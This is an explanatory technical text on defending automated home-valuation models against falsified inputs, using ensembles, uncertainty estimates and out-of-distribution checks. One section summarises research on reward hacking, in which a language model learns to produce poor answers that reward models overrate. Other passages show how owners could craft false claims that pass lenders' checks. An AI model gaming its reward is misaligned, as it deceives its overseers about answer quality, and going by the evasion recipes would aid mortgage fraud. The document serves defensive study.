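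### Protecting the confidence as well as the price

Neither of these methods protects a confidence score. Benfield and colleagues' model doesn't produce one, and the Kenyan formulas produce only a payment. A vendor could recalculate its FSD to include the errors caused by lying. In the invented town, where half the owners exaggerate, this would raise the average home's FSD from 7.5% to about 8.5%. That figure would be more accurate, but it would be the same for a true row and a false one, so it wouldn't help the lender decide which homes to review.

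Research on protecting the confidence itself has mostly used image classifiers. The usual starting point is adversarial training, which Ledda and colleagues write as:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each training image x, the program searches for the small change δ that most increases the network's error. It then adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce that error, keeping the correct label y the same.

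In 2024, Ledda and colleagues argued that adversarial training also protects a model's uncertainty estimates, without any special defence. They examined networks that other researchers had already adversarially trained on the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary training makes a network nearly certain of its answers, but adversarial training leaves it less certain, which narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach. The network is also less certain about genuine inputs, so a lender that kept its old cut-off would send more honest applicants for review.

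A narrower range doesn't guarantee that wrong answers receive more uncertainty than right ones. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many forms of adversarial training on images and found that several improved accuracy under attack but made uncertainty a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Suppose one network gets 40 of 100 attacked images wrong, and 35 of those errors are among its 40 least certain answers. A user who accepts the other 60 answers accepts 5 errors. Another network gets 30 wrong, but its certainty is unrelated to whether it is right. A user who accepts its 60 most certain answers accepts about 18 errors.

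To address this, Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training. The network gives each class a score of at least 1, which rises with the evidence for that class. Each class's probability is its score divided by the total. Scores of 20, 10 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 1 (50%, 25% and 25%), but the larger total represents stronger evidence.

During training, an attack computes the small change to an image that most shifts the logarithms of these scores. The network then learns to classify the normal image correctly, avoid unfounded evidence, and keep the scores of the normal and attacked images close together. If no logarithm shifts by more than 0.1, the total changes by at most about 11% and each probability by at most about 22%. The training encourages small shifts but doesn't guarantee them. The rule for rejecting an image also uses only the probabilities,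 so it would treat the two sets of scores above the same way.

On CIFAR-10, Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods, without extra computation. Their main comparison averages accuracy over normal and attacked images, so the average could rise even if accuracy on normal images fell. They acknowledge that adversarial training in general often reduces accuracy on normal images.

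These methods suit photographs better than home valuations. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a small change, so the network should give the same answer. But in the invented town, a home of 88 square metres is worth £24,000 more than one of 80 square metres, so a model trained to give both the same price would be wrong about at least one.

Training the model to keep only its confidence stable when an input is falsified is more realistic. It could stop the owner of a converted chapel from getting a much narrower value range by calling it a terraced house. However, if the lender has no other evidence of the building type, the model would have to give real terraced houses a wider range too.

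## Requiring several models to agree

A second model can sometimes provide evidence that the first one lacks. Suppose the owner of the converted chapel describes it as a terraced house. A model that adjusts the chapel's last sale price for changes in local prices doesn't use that description, so the false description doesn't affect its estimate. A large gap between the two models' estimates would give the lender a reason to look at the home.

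An ensemble uses several models to value the same home. Disagreement between them can reveal a false input or a home unlike those in their training data, but models that share a false input may agree closely on a wrong value.

### How disagreement becomes an uncertainty estimate

Suppose each model m in the ensemble gives a home a mean value μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble's value is μ*, the average of the means. Its variance is:

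ensemble variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ*)²

The average of σₘ² represents noise uncertainty, and the variance of the means represents model uncertainty. If two models value a home at 310 and 340 (in thousands of pounds), each with a spread of 30, the ensemble's value is 325. Its variance is 900 + 225 = 1,125, so its spread is 33.5.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, apply this formula to neural networks. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the average of this penalty over the recorded outcomes y:

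penalty = (log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

If a network misses a price by 60, the penalty is 5.4 when its predicted spread is 30, 4.6 when it is 60, and 6.4 when it is 600. Training therefore discourages both too much and too little confidence.

They recommend five networks, each starting from different random settings and seeing the training examples in a different order. This made the networks differ enough to be useful together. They also tried bagging, which trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but the results were worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually perform better with more data.

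If a vendor trains five networks that output only a price and uses the spread of the five prices as the uncertainty, the result leaves out the noise in sale prices. On a small artificial dataset, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this approach gave poorer ranges than networks that also output a variance. On the Boston housing data, their full method was about as good as two rival methods, with differences small enough to be due to chance.

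They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Uncertainty on the letters rose as they added networks, but the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. A false row that describes an ordinary home has the same advantage, because it resembles many examples in every model's training data.

### Ensembles of boosted trees

Boosted trees are more common in AVMs than neural networks. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) tested whether the same approach works for boosted trees. They trained ten models of 1,000 trees each, using random subsets of the data or added noise to make the models differ. They then mixed ordinary rows with rescaled rows from an unrelated dataset and checked whether the models disagreed more on the unrelated rows.

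On the Boston housing data, the models disagreed more on an unrelated row than on an ordinary one 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Total uncertainty, which also includes noise, was higher for the unrelated row only about 70% of the time. Results on ten regression datasets ranged from 45% to 100%, so an ensemble of trees can be no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The test was also fairly easy, since nobody had designed the unrelated rows to look like homes.

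Training and running ten models takes ten times as much computation as one, so Malinin and colleagues tried a lighter version that uses a single model at ten stages of training, from about halfway to the end, as the ensemble. On the Boston data, this version scored 49%, which is no better than chance. The stages share most of their trees, so they tend to make the same errors.

Total uncertainty predicted which ordinary rows would have large errors better than disagreement between the models did, and a single model's total uncertainty was about as good as the ensemble's. In the artificial examples, disagreement was also much smaller than the noise, so it barely changed the total. A lender should therefore ask for disagreement as a separate figure.

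Even a separate measure of disagreement between models may miss a home of 3,000 square metres. Boosted trees give constant estimates beyond the range of their training data, so if ten models give similar values to the largest homes in that data, they will also agree about this one.

### Models that share an input share the lie

The 80-square-metre home in the invented town is 4 km from the station and worth £325,000. The owner claims 100 square metres, and the lender takes the true distance from a map. With these inputs, the hedonic regression gives £385,000, and a boosted-tree model that also uses floor area gives £390,000. A third model, which adjusts the home's last sale price for the change in local prices, gives £330,000.

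Suppose the lender accepts a valuation when the highest estimate is no more than 10% above the lowest. The two models that use floor area differ by 1.3%, so they pass. Including the indexed sale price raises the gap to 18%, so the lender reviews the home. If each model has a stated spread of 30, the formula gives these results in thousands of pounds.

| Models | Average value | Disagreement | Total spread |
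|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and trees | 387.5 | 2.5 | 30.1 |
| Regression, trees and indexed sale price | 368.3 | 27.2 | 40.5 |

A smaller exaggeration passes the agreement rule. If a check against the register limits the owner's claim to 88 square metres, the regression gives £349,000, only 5.8% above the indexed price. Without the register check, the owner could claim 92 square metres and still pass. That would raise the regression's estimate by £36,000, compared with £24,000 under the register check, so the agreement rule is the looser limit here.

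The limit also moves with the indexed price. If that price were £350,000, about 8% above the true value, the original claim of 100 square metres would pass a comparison with the regression. An owner who looks up the last sale price and a local price index can estimate how much exaggeration the rule will allow.

### Correlated errors

Agreement is good evidence only when the models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two AVMs each have errors with a standard deviation of 8%. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 8% × √2 = 11.3%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both models were trained on similar sales and features, the difference has a standard deviation of 8% × √(2 × 0.2) = 5.1%. The correlated models agree more closely but are no more accurate.

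The table shows how a 10% rule would treat accurately described homes and homes whose false floor area adds £60,000, or 18.5% of the true value. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors and, for simplicity, measures the gap as a percentage of the true value. In the independent pair, only one model uses floor area.

| Pair of models | Honest homes flagged | False claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
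| Both use floor area, correlation 0.8 | 5% | 5% |
| Only one uses floor area, errors independent | 38% | 78% |

The correlated pair offers no protection, because a false claim raises both estimates by the same amount. The independent pair catches most of the false claims but also flags more than a third of honestly described homes. A mortgage lender can halve these false alarms by flagging a home only when the model that uses floor area gives the higher value. This would flag 19% of honestly described homes and still catch 77% of the false claims.

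A lender that judged ensembles by their false alarm rate would choose the correlated pair. It should test the models on falsified rows as well as genuine ones before deciding.

### When a crafted input transfers

Research on crafted inputs often concerns transfer, the tendency of an input crafted against one model to mislead another. A model may have a quirk, such as a tree threshold that adds £20,000 at 85 square metres. An input that exploits this threshold might have little effect on a model whose threshold is at 90, so averaging the valuations of several models would reduce the overall effect.

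A false floor area transfers between models for the more basic reason that larger homes sell for more, so any accurate model that uses floor area will raise its estimate. Making the models more accurate doesn't help, and may bring their wrong estimates closer together. This is consistent with the wine experiment of Arce and colleagues, where an attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who did.

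Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training networks to make less correlated predictions. This could make the models' quirks differ, but they would all still respond to floor area in the same way unless at least one gave it too little weight, which would make that model less accurate for honest owners. A lender would do better to give one of the models a different source of information.

### What should differ between the models

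The table lists the main ways to make the members of an ensemble differ. Its last two columns are judgements about ordinary property valuation for a lender with no other checks.

| What differs | Example | What disagreement can expose | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Five networks trained on the same sales | Some homes unlike the training data | A false floor area |
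| Training sales | Each model learns from a separate group of sales | A false sale that entered only one group | A false floor area |
| Features | One model uses floor area, another the last sale price | A false floor area | A falsehood in something both use, such as the address |
| Vendor | Two companies with separate records | An error in one company's records | A false fact that both companies receive |

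Models from different vendors may not be fully independent, because the vendors can buy the same public records, train their models on the same sales and receive the same form from the borrower. A lender can test this by changing one input at a time and recording which estimates change. If a higher floor area raises every estimate, the ensemble has no independent check on floor area.

The indexed sale price needs a previous sale and misses any changes to the home since then, so an honest owner who has built an extension would fail the agreement rule. The index can also be badly wrong for individual homes. *Measurement error in residential property valuation* (Glennon, Kiefer and Mayock, 2018) reports that in four large US counties, the bias from using popular house price indices in this way rose from near zero in 2005 to between 26% and 113% in 2010.

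Suppose an index overvalues the home in the invented town by 26%, at about £410,000. The lender then flags an honest owner's estimate of £325,000 because it is too far below the index's value, while the false estimate of £385,000 is close enough to pass. The lender should therefore keep measuring the index model's errors on recent sales, especially when the market changes quickly.

The ensemble formula needs a variance from each model, which is a problem when the models come from different vendors. Clear Capital's *AVM Testing* warns that there is no standard way to produce an FSD, so an FSD of 7% may represent different levels of accuracy at different vendors. Before combining the models, a lender can multiply each vendor's FSD by a correction based on recent sales. For example, if errors are typically 1.3 times as large as a vendor's FSD implies, the lender would raise an FSD of 7% to 9.1%.

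### Mean, median or lowest estimate

After checking that the models agree, a lender still has to choose a value. Averaging the models' estimates is usually more accurate than relying on a single model when the data hasn't been manipulated. Hong and Kim (2022) explain in *Combination of machine learning-based automatic valuation models for residential properties in South Korea* that one model's error can partly offset another's. Glennon and colleagues also improved accuracy by combining forecasts on Florida data.

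Averaging models reduces error less when their errors are more correlated. If three unbiased AVMs each have a typical error of 8%, averaging them reduces it to 4.6% when their errors are independent, but only to 7.4% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Errors caused by false inputs don't cancel out in the same way. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the estimates of £385,000, £390,000 and £330,000 for the home worth £325,000. The last column gives the average error on homes with honest inputs for three unbiased, independent AVMs with errors of 8%.

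| Value used | Result with the false floor area | Overvaluation | Average error on honest homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | £368,000 | £43,000 | 0% |
| Median | £385,000 | £60,000 | 0% |
| Lowest | £330,000 | £5,000 | −6.8% |
| Highest | £390,000 | £65,000 | +6.8% |

The median protects against a minority of bad estimates, but here two of the three models use the false floor area. If the lender replaced the tree model with one that ignored floor area and gave £335,000, the median would fall to that figure. With five models, the median protects well only if no more than two of them use the false input.

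Using the lowest estimate gives the most protection in this example, but it undervalues accurately described homes and would prevent some honest borrowers from getting the loan they need. It also works only against attempts to raise the value. A taxpayer who understates the floor area would benefit if the tax office used the lowest estimate.

A lender could avoid much of this harm by using the mean or median for ordinary applications and the lowest estimate only to test whether the loan is safe. If the lowest estimate supports the loan, disagreement between the models hardly matters. If it doesn't, and the models disagree by more than the limit, the lender can pay for a valuation.

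### The cost of choosing the highest estimate

A broker can obtain an inflated value without falsifying anything by ordering valuations from several AVMs and submitting the highest. If three AVMs have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, the highest error averages 0.846 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 8%, the submitted value is on average about 6.8% too high, or £22,000 on a home worth £325,000.

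This happens even though each AVM is unbiased over all the homes it values. The average excess is 4.5% with two AVMs and 9.3% with five. Correlation between the AVMs reduces the excess, to about 3% for three AVMs with a correlation of 0.8. Independent models work best for checking a valuation, but they are also the most profitable for a broker who can choose among them.

The Federal Reserve and four other US agencies jointly issued the *Credit Risk Management Guidance for Home Equity Lending*. According to a la mode's *AVMs owners estimate of value under federal banking regulator scrutiny*, the guidance tells lenders to prevent "value shopping", because choosing the highest of several values can lead to systematic overvaluation.

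A lender can follow this advice by ranking the AVMs in advance by their tested accuracy for each type of home. The lender, rather than the broker, then orders the valuation from the top-ranked model and moves to the next only if that model can't value the home. It should also record every order, including values that nobody used. A broker whose applications often follow several orders may be looking for the highest value.

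Choosing the estimate with the smallest FSD isn't a safe alternative. Vendors calculate FSDs differently, so the lender could end up favouring the vendor that most understates its errors. An owner could also affect the choice by describing a converted chapel as a terraced house, which may reduce the FSD of the model that relies on the false description.

### How early ensemble defences failed

Much of the early work on crafted inputs and ensembles concerned images. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked:

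- **Feature squeezing** classifies an image in its original form, with fewer colours and after smoothing, and rejects it if the answers differ too much.
- **An ensemble of specialists** combines a network that knows every class with others that each know only some of them. Low agreement warns the user that someone may have altered the image.
- **A set of three detectors** looks for altered images in different ways and rejects an image if any detector objects.

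The attack searched for a small change that misled all the members at once. Against the specialists, for example, it minimised the squared size of the change plus a penalty for each network that didn't give the attacker's chosen answer. Each extra network added a term to this sum but didn't require a different kind of attack.

The attack succeeded against feature squeezing and the specialists on every image the researchers tried, and the crafted images also got past the three detectors. The table shows the average size of the changes, measured as straight-line distance with each pixel scaled from 0 to 1.

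| Defence | Images | Change needed without a defence | Change needed against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The ensembles made attacks harder, but He and colleagues judged that people would still find the changes small or imperceptible. On digits, most of the benefit of feature squeezing came from colour reduction, which alone forced attackers to make a change of 3.86. On photographs, attacking colour reduction alone required a change of 0.95, more than the 0.60 needed against the whole ensemble. A combined defence should hardly be easier to beat than one of its parts, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes.

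The crafted images also produced more agreement than ordinary ones. With feature squeezing on photographs, the average disagreement score was 0.168 for crafted images and 0.225 for normal ones. The specialist models all gave the attacker's answer. A lender who treated such agreement as a reason for more confidence would trust these crafted inputs more than genuine ones.

He and colleagues investigated why adding detectors helped so little by crafting images against each detector and trying them on the other two. Images crafted against one of the stronger detectors got past the weakest 92–96% of the time, while those crafted against the weakest got past the others only 18–21% of the time. An ensemble that includes an easily misled member may therefore protect little better than its stronger members alone.

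*ATHENA* (2020) argues for combining many weak defences that fail in different ways. It trains each classifier on a differently transformed version of the images and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. This variety could make an attack harder to find for someone with limited knowledge of the system. But an attacker with access to every classifier can search for an input that misleads the whole ensemble.

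He and colleagues used samples of only 100 images and assumed full knowledge of the models, which few homeowners would have. A lender could therefore expect an ensemble to stop some attacks that rely on one model's quirks. But the 2022 attack on uncertainty described earlier misled an ensemble trained to resist attack.

### Searching for disagreement between reward models

More recent evidence comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train the language model to obtain high scores, so it can learn to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. As with the valuation problem, the process searches for inputs that receive a high score, whether or not that score is accurate.

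Developers have used the average score of several reward models, or that average minus a penalty for disagreement. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that earlier work found such ensembles slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. They instead use disagreement between models to find bad answers, then train the reward model on those answers.

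Their method has four steps:

1. Take a target reward model with score R₁ and another with score R₂. Train a language model to write answers that maximise R₁ − λR₂, where λ is greater than 1, while keeping R₁ above the average score of ordinary answers to the same question.
2. Keep the answers for which this difference is far larger than for ordinary answers.
3. Pair each with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as better. Add about 1,000 pairs to the training data.
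4. Retrain the reward model from the beginning and repeat the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

The large weight λ matters because maximising the gap alone could produce a good answer that gets high but different scores from the two models. In one test, removing the unequal weights reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked human judges to compare 50 pairs of answers for each. An attack counted as successful if the judges preferred the ordinary answer but the model scored the crafted one higher. This happened in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs for the three models. One model overrated answers that just repeated the question, another overrated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

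These attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the reward models. This is only limited evidence in favour of ensembles, because the search had favoured answers that a second model scored low and was therefore likely to find flaws the models didn't share. An attacker trying to pass an agreement check would instead search for answers that both models overrated.

The language model improved for two to three times as many training steps with reward models trained on the crafted answers as with ordinary ones. Its best performance improved only slightly in a test where another reward model supplied the correct scores. Adding many more than 1,000 crafted answers made the results worse, probably because the answers were too similar. Two rounds of the method took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

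### What carries over to valuation

A vendor could run the same search on AVMs. Suppose one model adds £30,000 for a lift in any flat, while another adds it only above the ground floor. The search would find ground-floor flats with lifts, where the estimates differ by £30,000. If past sales show that a lift adds nothing on the ground floor, the vendor can add more sales of such flats to the training data to correct the first model.

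The labelling step is harder for homes. Bukharin and colleagues could assume that an answer with extreme disagreement was probably bad, so they didn't need people to label the training pairs. But a home on which AVMs disagree might be a genuine lighthouse that is worth its high valuation. The vendor would need a sale price or a professional valuation to label it, and some of the rows the search produces may not match any real home.

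In their results, disagreement between models had almost no relation to the quality of ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but its correlation with the quality of answers produced by the attack was −0.70. If AVMs behave similarly, a lender that deducted a little from every estimate in proportion to disagreement would mostly penalise honest owners at random. Reviewing only the homes with unusually large disagreement would make more sense, although nobody appears to have tested this on property valuations.

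Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate. This is its main weakness, and it limits any agreement rule. In valuation, two models that both use the owner's floor area would give similar estimates for the false claim of 100 square metres, so the search would miss it. Adding the indexed sale price to the search would expose the false claim.

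## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) check would probably flag a 3,000-square-metre home that an ensemble of tree models can miss. The check scores how far a home's features are from those of past sales, ignoring the price, and the lender reviews any home that scores above a cut-off.

Out-of-distribution tests catch carelessly falsified inputs and homes so unusual that the model has to extrapolate. Like a confidence score, they can't catch a plausible false input, which can even look more typical of the training data than the true one.

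### Distance from the average home

The Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a row and the average, adjusted for features that rise and fall together. It requires only the averages, standard deviations and correlations of past sales, and assumes that those sales form a single, roughly oval cloud. For two features with correlation r, the squared distance is:

D² = (a² − 2r·a·d + d²) / (1 − r²)

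If both features follow a normal curve, 99% of honest homes score below 9.21.

Suppose larger homes in the invented town tend to be further from the station, with a correlation of 0.6, and the model still values a home at 400 + 60a − 45d. The table shows the true home and four false claims about it.

| Row | D² | D² if the check ignores the correlation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m², 4 km (true) | 2.89 | 1.25 | £325,000 |
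| 100 m², 4 km | 1.02 | 1.25 | £385,000 |
| 124 m², 4 km | 2.89 | 3.89 | £457,000 |
| 100 m², 1 km | 2.89 | 1.25 | £475,000 |
| 140 m², 0.25 km | 20.3 | 8.5 | £617,500 |

Inflating the area from 80 to 100 square metres lowers the score from 2.89 to 1.02, because the typical home 4 km from the station has 102 square metres. The owner can claim 124 square metres, and gain £132,000, before the score returns to 2.89. A taxpayer has less scope to understate the area, since claiming 60 square metres raises the score to 7.9.

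The claim of 140 square metres at 0.25 km from the station fails by a wide margin because large homes that close are rare in this town. Neither value is extreme on its own, so a check that ignored the correlation between size and distance would pass the row with a score of 8.5.

If the lender takes the distance from a map, the owner can still claim up to 147 square metres and pass the out-of-distribution (OOD) check. Comparing the claim with a register limited the same owner to 88 square metres, so an OOD check is a poor substitute for a record of the floor area.

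Adding features lets any single feature deviate further before the check flags it. Going from two uncorrelated features to ten raises the 99% cut-off from 9.21 to 23.2. An owner whose home is average in every other respect can then misstate one feature by 4.8 standard deviations, up from 3.0.

### Distance to the nearest sales

The Mahalanobis distance works badly when the sales form several clusters. If half the homes in a town are flats of about 50 square metres and half are houses of about 130, a home of 90 square metres gets a score of zero even though no home of that size has been sold.

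A nearest-neighbour check measures the distance from the new row to the closest past sales, for example the average distance to the nearest ten. It doesn't assume the data has any particular shape, but the builder has to put all the features on one scale, which is awkward for categories. A common method gives each building type its own column, with a one for the home's type and zeros elsewhere. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) notes that switching category then always moves the row by the same large distance. That distance is √2. If the builder measures floor area in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about 20 square metres, changing a flat to a house counts as much as adding 28 square metres. That equivalence is arbitrary, so the builder has to decide how much a change of type should count.

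A single cut-off also assumes that sales are about equally dense everywhere. The local outlier factor relaxes this assumption by comparing a row's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from each other. A farmhouse 0.5 from its nearest sales scores about 1 if those sales are also 0.5 apart, while a city flat at the same distance from its nearest sales scores about 10 if they are only 0.05 apart.

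### Random cuts and tree leaves

An isolation forest is a set of trees built from random cuts. Each cut picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, and the cutting continues until it has separated the rows. Unusual rows tend to end up alone after only a few cuts. If ten homes range from 60 to 100 square metres and an eleventh has 300, the first cut on floor area has an 83% chance of falling between 100 and 300, which isolates the large home at once.

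The method needs no distance scale, so it suits mixed data better than nearest neighbours. But it makes no cuts beyond the largest value in the training data. A flat of 3,000 square metres therefore gets the same score as one of 343 square metres in the Oslo data, if their other features match. That score may still be high enough to flag the larger flat.

The valuation model's own trees can also provide a check. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had shown on handwritten digits that small changes to the input easily mislead boosted trees and random forests. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, suspected that such inputs reach combinations of leaves that no training example reaches. Their check works as follows:

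1. Record which leaf each training example reaches in every tree.
2. Do the same for the new row.
3. Compare the new row with one training example and count the trees in which their leaves differ.
4. Repeat this for all the training examples and keep the smallest count. A high count means that the combination is unusual.

Even a small model can have many combinations of leaves that no record in the data reaches. On the California housing data, Devos and colleagues trained a model of just eight trees, each at most five levels deep. It had 385,214 possible combinations of leaves, and the roughly 20,600 records could reach at most about 5% of them.

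The check was tested on eight classification datasets, typically with 500 crafted rows mixed into 2,500 ordinary ones. It was the best of five methods overall and usually took less than a millisecond per row. Isolation forests and the local outlier factor did poorly in most settings because the crafted rows were still close to real data. Both methods did better on some datasets when the changes were large.

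On one dataset, the model's own uncertainty score averaged 0.017 for ordinary rows and 0.68 for rows with the smallest change that altered the answer. For rows with much larger changes, the average fell to 0.008, so the model was more certain about these wrong answers than about ordinary rows.

The leaf check should help against inputs that exploit a quirk of the trees. It would do little against the false claim of 100 square metres, which reaches the same leaves as real homes of that size. It also can't distinguish 343 square metres from 3,000, because both are above the last threshold. Devos and colleagues compare each row only with training examples that have the same predicted class. A vendor would have to adapt this for prices, perhaps by comparing each home with sales in a similar price range.

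### Density models and autoencoders

A density model estimates how common each combination of features is and flags the rare ones. One type, called a flow, is a neural network that stretches and bends the data until it follows a normal distribution, where rarity is easy to calculate.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a row into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the row from them. The check flags rows that the network rebuilds badly, on the assumption that it rebuilds only rows like its training data well. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail completely.

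Their proof starts with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. In the invented town, with its correlation of 0.6, the main direction is the diagonal along which area and distance rise together. If the model keeps only that direction, the squared error of the rebuilt row is:

error = (a − d)² / 2

The true home has an error of 1.1, the claim of 100 square metres at 4 km has 0.1, and the claim of 140 square metres at 0.25 km has 8. Mahalanobis distance ranks these three in the same order. But a home of 290 square metres, 17.5 km from the station, is ten standard deviations from the average on both features (a = 10 and d = 10), and its error is zero. It passes the check as perfectly normal, although its Mahalanobis score would be 125.

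The same thing happens with any number of features. The directions the model keeps form a flat surface with no edge, and the model rebuilds every row on it perfectly. An attacker can start from a real row on the surface and move any distance outwards along it. Bouman and Heskes show that a fully trained linear autoencoder has the same flaw. They also found similar regions far from the data in non-linear autoencoders trained on small artificial datasets. Some networks also rebuilt rows in the empty space between two clusters. Earlier researchers had added a distance check on the compressed numbers, but Bouman and Heskes's experiments suggest that this doesn't always work.

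An autoencoder can also learn to rebuild false rows in its training data. If one owner in five exaggerated their home's features and nobody corrected the records, the check would treat exaggeration as normal. The vendor should train the autoencoder on homes whose features someone has verified.

### Which checks suit property records

Property records mix numbers, categories and missing values, and many AVMs are boosted trees. The table gives rough judgements of how well each check suits this kind of data and model.

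| Check | Neural network needed? | Numbers and categories together | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Awkward, since a category has no natural average | Gaps between clusters |
| Nearest neighbours | No | Workable with a carefully chosen scale | Lies that resemble a real sale |
| Isolation forest | No | Good | Odd combinations of ordinary values |
| Flow | Yes, separate from the AVM | Needs adapting | Varies between datasets |
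| Autoencoder | Yes, separate from the AVM | Workable with suitable coding | Extreme rows in a familiar direction |
| Tree leaves | No, but the AVM must use trees | Good | Values beyond the last threshold |

Many published checks work only on neural networks, because they use the network's class probabilities, internal values or gradients. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour checks can measure distances using either the original features or a network's internal values. A vendor with a tree model can use only the versions based on the original features.

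### Evidence from hospital records

Some of the most detailed tests on tables of mixed data come from intensive care. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether patients would die in hospital, using 588 features calculated from measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. They then checked whether the models' predictions were less certain for patients unlike those in the training data.

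One test multiplied a randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. As the value became more extreme, most uncertainty measures wrongly showed the models becoming more confident. This included ensembles of the kind that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed. An autoencoder and a simple density model did not have this problem.

In another test, Ulmer and colleagues left whole groups of patients out of the training data, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted in an emergency, and reintroduced them later. Every method, including the autoencoder and the density model, failed to recognise almost all the groups as unfamiliar. The exception was newborns, whose measurements differ greatly from those of adults. The failure matters because the predictions were also worse for some of these groups. Among emergency admissions, the models gave a patient who died a higher risk than one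 who survived in 71–74% of pairs, compared with about 85% for patients in general.

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the comparison with 24 methods. The table shows some of the results on a dataset of 54,826 patients. Each figure is the chance that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher OOD score than a familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Check | Patients from another dataset | Younger patients, after training on the over-70s | One value multiplied by 10 | One value multiplied by 1,000 |
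|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 97% | 50% | 84% | 91% |
| Autoencoder | 97% | 50% | 81% | 90% |
| Flow | 100% | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| Mahalanobis, inside a network | 97% | 52% | 74% | 91% |
| The same network's confidence | 64% | 47% | 49% | 17% |

The checks easily detected patients from another dataset, but none could detect the younger patients. This may not be a flaw in the checks, because a 65-year-old's readings can be identical to a 75-year-old's, leaving nothing in the row to distinguish them.

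Checks based on distance or density also recognised most of the multiplied values, while using the network's confidence to detect them was far worse than guessing. This result is of limited use for valuation, since a range check would catch most floor areas that are ten times too large with almost no effort. An OOD check adds more when each value is ordinary but the combination is strange, and multiplying a single feature doesn't test that very directly.

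No method was best in every test. On a second dataset, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the checks on patients from one care unit and tested them on patients from other units. An autoencoder scored 79%, but the flow that had detected every patient from another dataset scored only 32%. A model designed for mixed data performed close to chance in many of the tests. A vendor should therefore compare several checks on its own sales data before choosing one.

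*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tested a newer kind of network on the same hospital benchmark. The paper notes that, by default, its detector checks only how each feature is distributed on its own. Such a check could pass the home of 140 square metres at 0.25 km, so the vendor should ask whether a new method accounts for combinations of features.

Unusual homes may be easier to detect than unusual patients in one respect, because a row in an AVM with ten or so features can be unusual in far fewer ways. But neither hospital study tested its check against someone trying to get past it.

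### Making a false row look familiar

An owner who knows the rule can look for the claim that gives the highest estimate and still passes. In the invented town, with a correlation of 0.6 and a cut-off of 9.21, that claim is about 131 square metres at 1.7 km, which raises the estimate from £325,000 for the true home to about £547,000. An owner who keeps the score no higher than the true row's 2.89 can still claim 113 square metres at 2 km and get £483,000.

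Copying a real home is simpler and requires no calculation. If the owner finds a home that sold for £475,000 and enters its features, the nearest-neighbour distance is zero and the entry reaches the same leaf as that home in every tree. The lender can't treat a perfect match as suspicious, because honestly described flats in the same block often have identical records.

Researchers have mostly attacked tabular models without trying to keep the altered inputs close to real data. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks and found that none was both the most successful and the least conspicuous. All five tended to change every numerical feature, much like the attack on wine ratings that gave one indicator a negative value.

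He, Stevens and their colleagues designed an attack that avoids this. They train a type of autoencoder on real rows, including their categories, and encode the row they want to change. The attack then searches for a small change δ to the compressed numbers z, and the decoder turns z + δ into a new row. The search minimises:

λ × (how far the classifier is from making the desired mistake) + ‖δ‖²

The number λ sets how much a successful attack matters relative to keeping the change small. Because the decoder learned from real data, it tends to produce rows whose features fit together. In the town, it might raise the number of bedrooms along with the floor area.

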